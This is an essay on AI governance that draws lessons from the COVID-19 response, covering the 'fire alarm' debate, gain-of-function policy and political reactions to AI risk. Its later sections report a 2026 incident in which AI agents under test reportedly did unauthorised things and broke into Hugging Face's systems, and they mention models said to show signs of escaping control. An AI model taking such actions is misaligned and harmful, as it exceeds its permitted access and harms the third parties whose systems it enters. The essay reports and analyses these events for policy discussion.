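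Vaccines are a clearer success. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, manufacture and distribute them quickly. The government backed several candidates at once and paid for production before trials had shown which ones worked, knowing that some of the money would be wasted. American regulators authorised two vaccines that December, less than a year after the virus's genome became public, whereas new vaccines had usually taken many years. The programme was only partly responsible for this. It placed a large advance order for the first of the two, from Pfizer and BioNTech, but the American government did not fund that vaccine's development. Britain had approved the same vaccine slightly earlier and was the first country to do so.

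Warp Speed shows that a government can act rather than "wait and see", even when it is certain to waste some money protecting against an uncertain outcome. But it began after more than 80,000 Americans had died, so it is evidence of what institutions can do in crisis mode, and Shah doubted that AI would provoke that mode in time. The program also had an unusually well-defined goal, and companies stood to profit from reaching it.

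Cooperation between countries was much less impressive. The Independent Panel reported in 2021 that rich countries had secured enough vaccine doses to cover their populations twice over, while fewer than one person in a hundred in the poorest countries had received a first dose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites vaccine coordination during the pandemic as one precedent for a worldwide system that could halt dangerous AI training, but that record is not very encouraging.

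### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Krakovna expected the "no fire alarm" hypothesis to hold even in a slow takeoff. The hypothesis comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room ignored it. Each student could take the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong, and nobody wants to be the one who panics. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm solves this problem by letting everyone know at the same moment that it is socially acceptable to leave. He expected no equivalent signal for general AI, and argued that people who wait until worry is respectable will wait too long.

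WHO issued its official alarm about COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when it declared an international health emergency, but most governments did not respond. As the virus spread, many people pressed WHO to call it a pandemic, a word that has no formal meaning in the international rules on health emergencies. WHO did so on 11 March, and many governments took concerted action that month. Hospitals were also filling up by then, so the word may have had little influence. A similar official alarm for AI might achieve just as little as the January one unless governments had agreed beforehand how they would respond.

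Matthew Barnett thought the comparison was unfair to AI. In early 2020, it took months of careful data analysis to show that the virus was worse than seasonal flu. Most people could not see its effects around them, and it mainly killed old people, whose deaths he thought people tend to discount. He thought the effects of AI would be as obvious as the effects of cars are to anyone who goes outside. In a slow takeoff, AI would be doing much important work well before the most dramatic changes.

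Krakovna found this reasonable and said she was not very confident in her parallel. But she replied that earlier epidemics should have made people readier to take a new one seriously, and that the virus was clearly more contagious than flu from the start. She also distinguished noticing today's AI from expecting much more powerful AI soon. If every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would worry more about general AI, while others would say that their own robot showed no sign of trying to take over the world. She predicted that the share of people who take the risk seriously would rise steadily, with no broad consensus until late.

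Recent American polls show that concern is now common. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The agreement across parties is also evidence, for now, against Wei Dai's expectation that the issue would become partisan.

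Two polls from one autumn cannot show whether concern rose steadily. They do suggest that Americans can now worry about AI without seeming eccentric, which is the main purpose of a fire alarm. Whether this contradicts Krakovna depends on how near general AI is. If it is decades away, a majority became worried early and she was too pessimistic. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the majority formed about a year before AI could replace the best researchers, and "relatively late in the game" is a fair description. People can also be "somewhat" concerned without supporting any particular policy, and Krakovna's argument depends on institutions acting, which public worry does not guarantee.

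### "Think back to February 2020"

In February 2026 the comparison with early 2020 reached a much wider audience. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to remember the weeks when only a few people were talking about a distant virus. Shumer, who runs an AI company, thought the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He said AI could now do the technical part of his job, and he expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience within a few years. He advised individuals to pay for the best AI models, spend an hour a day experimenting with them, build up savings and be cautious about debt.

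Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, replied that anyone who opens with a pandemic that killed millions will spread fear, even unintentionally. They saw AI as an opportunity open to everyone and worried that frightened voters would push legislators to restrict it. They preferred tax credits for training workers and laws protecting people's right to use AI. They added that the panicked behaviour of 2020 had been badly calibrated even for a pandemic.

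Chilson and Frazier complain partly about tone, and they agree with Shumer that the change is large. Neither side discusses Krakovna's question of what institutions do with a warning they have already received. Shumer uses February 2020 to illustrate a fast, surprising change, in which most people notice nothing and three weeks later their lives are different. That is close to Barnett's view of the pandemic as a fast takeoff, and the natural response is for each person to prepare early. Krakovna used the same month to illustrate how institutions respond to warnings. If she is right, individual preparation will not help much, because practice with AI tools does not protect anyone from a dangerous system that governments and companies failed to stop. Chilson and Frazier would probably reject the early government action she wanted. Their warning against overreaction is a respectable position,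 and it is also the kind that she expected to sound prudent until it was too late.

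## What changed after COVID-19 and after the 2026 breach by AI agents

Krakovna's conclusion applies "unless our institutions improve", and many people expect a warning shot to improve them. A warning shot is a harmful event that shows a larger one is possible. The pandemic and a break-in by AI agents in July 2026 were both warning shots, and both have now had time to affect policy.

### Krakovna's review of her own post

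After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna reviewed her post, stood by the overall analogy, and added new failures. Canada and Britain had banned some travel when Omicron was already spreading in both countries, too late for a ban to work. People had taken a long time to agree that masks mattered and that the virus spread through the air, and effort was still going into disinfecting surfaces in many buildings.

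Krakovna's most important addition concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as easier spread. She thought there was a real possibility that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. That possibility alone made the pandemic a warning about this research, but she knew of no significant new effort to ban it.

Krakovna took some hope from governments' generally faster reaction to Omicron than to the original virus. Institutions might get better at heeding warnings with practice, at least when the new danger resembles an old one, so they might also learn something from disasters caused by weaker AI. But Omicron was another variant of a disease that governments had been fighting for almost two years, and they would have much less practice with an unfamiliar kind of AI failure.

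### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

In October 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, based a much more pessimistic argument on the same research. Since early 2021 he had been urging people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He told them that if they could not get the world to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they would not get it to coordinate on AI.

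He thought AI was the harder case for two reasons. Gain-of-function research often depends on public money, and he dismissed its supporters as a handful of researchers who find it interesting and possibly useful, while AI companies have enormous economic reasons to continue. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is also more abstract than the argument that a virus could, especially just after a virus has caused one. By late 2022, he wrote, campaigners against gain-of-function research had achieved "approximately nothing", and the American government was still funding this dangerous work.

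The argument is weaker because nobody had shown that a laboratory caused the pandemic. Officials who thought the virus came from animals could see a ban as addressing a different problem. An AI accident might leave less doubt about its cause. But doubt about the virus's origin does not explain why governments also neglected measures that would help against a virus from any source. The Biden administration's main spending plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but none of it remained when the plan became law.

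Soares considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might require only small and imprecise government action, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy with this, but he thought anyone relying on it had to explain why they would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

### Replies to Soares

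One commenter replied with a list of threats that governments had acted on sensibly, or at least strongly. It included the 11 September attacks, the Y2K date bug in computers, and the American programme to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. In some of these cases governments acted before any disaster. He thought the response depended on factors such as whether the danger affects decision-makers personally, whether they have options ready, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether it makes a good political story.

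Another reply was that governments can do one task well and an easier one badly, so COVID-19 is a single example and not overwhelming evidence. The pandemic response was itself uneven, since the US government wasted February 2020 but launched Operation Warp Speed in May. The commenter who reported this reply still put the chance of sane government behaviour on AI at perhaps 10%, which would leave Soares mostly right. Others thought Soares had given up too soon. Someone who worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found it easy to influence, and a commenter with experience of institutions said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law.

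A defender of Soares replied that he had never claimed governments always fail. In his view, AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, including the successes on the list. Relying on governments would require some sign that outsiders can make one perform better than any government ever has. The pandemic was probably the best chance to show this, and the campaigners did not even get a response as good as the one to Y2K. The defender also quoted Yudkowsky, who argued that nuclear weapons were easier to control because many countries have no uranium to mine and a more powerful bomb does not make its owner richer.

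This defence is coherent, but it makes COVID-19 less important to the argument, because most of the pessimism now comes from the belief that AI is extraordinarily hard to make safe. Someone can accept everything Soares wrote about the pandemic and still find the list of successes encouraging if they think that ordinary measures, such as testing, incident reports and a power to halt dangerous projects, would help a good deal.

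### Pandemic policy since 2022

One commenter asked Soares whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind. Two and a half years later, on 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The order also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Officials had 120 days to replace the Biden administration's 2024 review rules. They missed the September 2025 deadline, although the National Institutes of Health had by then suspended dozens of studies.

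The order counts against the claim that warning shots achieve nothing. It also fits the commenter's point about political stories, since the Trump administration maintains that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. But Soares was right about speed and scope. He had asked for worldwide coordination, and five years after the pandemic began, one country had paused its own funding through an order that any later president can revoke. A few embarrassing accidents at federal laboratories, which killed nobody, had earlier led the United States to a similar pause within months. In October 2014 it paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and it lifted that pause in 2017.

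The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted on 20 May 2025, is better evidence for the critics. In the committee vote, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. But it does not ban gain-of-function research, and it leaves the most contentious question to an annex. The annex is meant to settle how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and how much of the resulting vaccines and drugs they get in return. No country can sign until the member states adopt the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

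The United States is not part of the arrangement. It left the negotiations in January 2025, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect a year later. A pandemic treaty can do some good without the United States, but an AI treaty would do much less, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

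OpenAI also wasted a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed agents doing things they were not allowed to do about a month before 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In a technical report in August, OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Soares puts more hope in companies than in governments, but this episode does not support that view, since the people who let the warnings pass worked at a leading AI developer.

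Washington reacted quickly, at least in public. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The same day, members of the House presented a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 9 September members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, called the company's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

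Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman declined to appear. "These are our warning shots," said Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He thought the leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public, so nobody in government knows how common they are. Governments likewise did not know how widespread the virus was in early 2020.

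The legal response began under existing laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### Company promises and federal testing

In the 2022 discussion, one person suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading companies to slow down or focus on safety even if policy did not change. OpenAI did something like this after the 2026 breach, pausing some model work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

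At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a four-point accord with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as self-regulation. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some with a White House task force. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the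 promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These steps are some progress, and they came within five months. Whether they matter depends on what the auditors find and how the companies respond. Such arrangements can also lapse. Britain's influenza planning board, for example, stopped meeting for a year.

The most forceful federal measure may owe little to the breach. The breach may have hastened it, but the administration had already changed direction by then. It was proposing to vet AI models on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The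 Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Bills in Congress

By 4 December, Congress had passed no law in response to the breach. California's and the European Union's laws on advanced AI predate it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August a Democratic congressman wanted to add rules on containing models because of the breach, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). But in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By the end of the month,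 bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

The breach was not the main reason for the Senate effort. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse notes that people close to the negotiations said the resignation of an Anthropic researcher had largely motivated one bipartisan bill. If so, those senators responded more to one person's public alarm than to an actual break-in.

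By early December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Backers | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
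| MONITOR Act | Democrat | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two Democrats, one Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, but even a good law passed in response to a warning can come too late. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would begin in July 2028. By then the AI Futures Project's forecast date of 2027 would have passed, and Hobbhahn's two years would end a few months later. The delay would not make the law useless, because the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once.

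### Has AI risk become partisan?

Wei Dai's 2020 prediction that AI risk would become partisan looks wrong so far, at least in Congress. Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the breach (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing together for a vote on their AI bill. At the hearing, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause.

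The senators disagreed mainly about China, but not along party lines. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, also feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents run out of control when it restricts the internet so tightly.

Dai may still prove right. The revised FRONTIER Act has lost its formal Republican co-sponsor, although Hashim and colleagues say talks with him continue, and a presidential election is two years away. Dai's broader fear, that politics would prevent an effective response, has held up better than the partisan mechanism he proposed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus in September partly to Trump's opposition to regulation. Competition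 with China gives members of both parties a respectable reason to resist limits, so a dangerous AI system does not have to recruit them as the "allies" Dai imagined.

That reason is weaker if China's leaders are worried too. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but American officials could test how serious the government is by proposing limits that would bind both countries.
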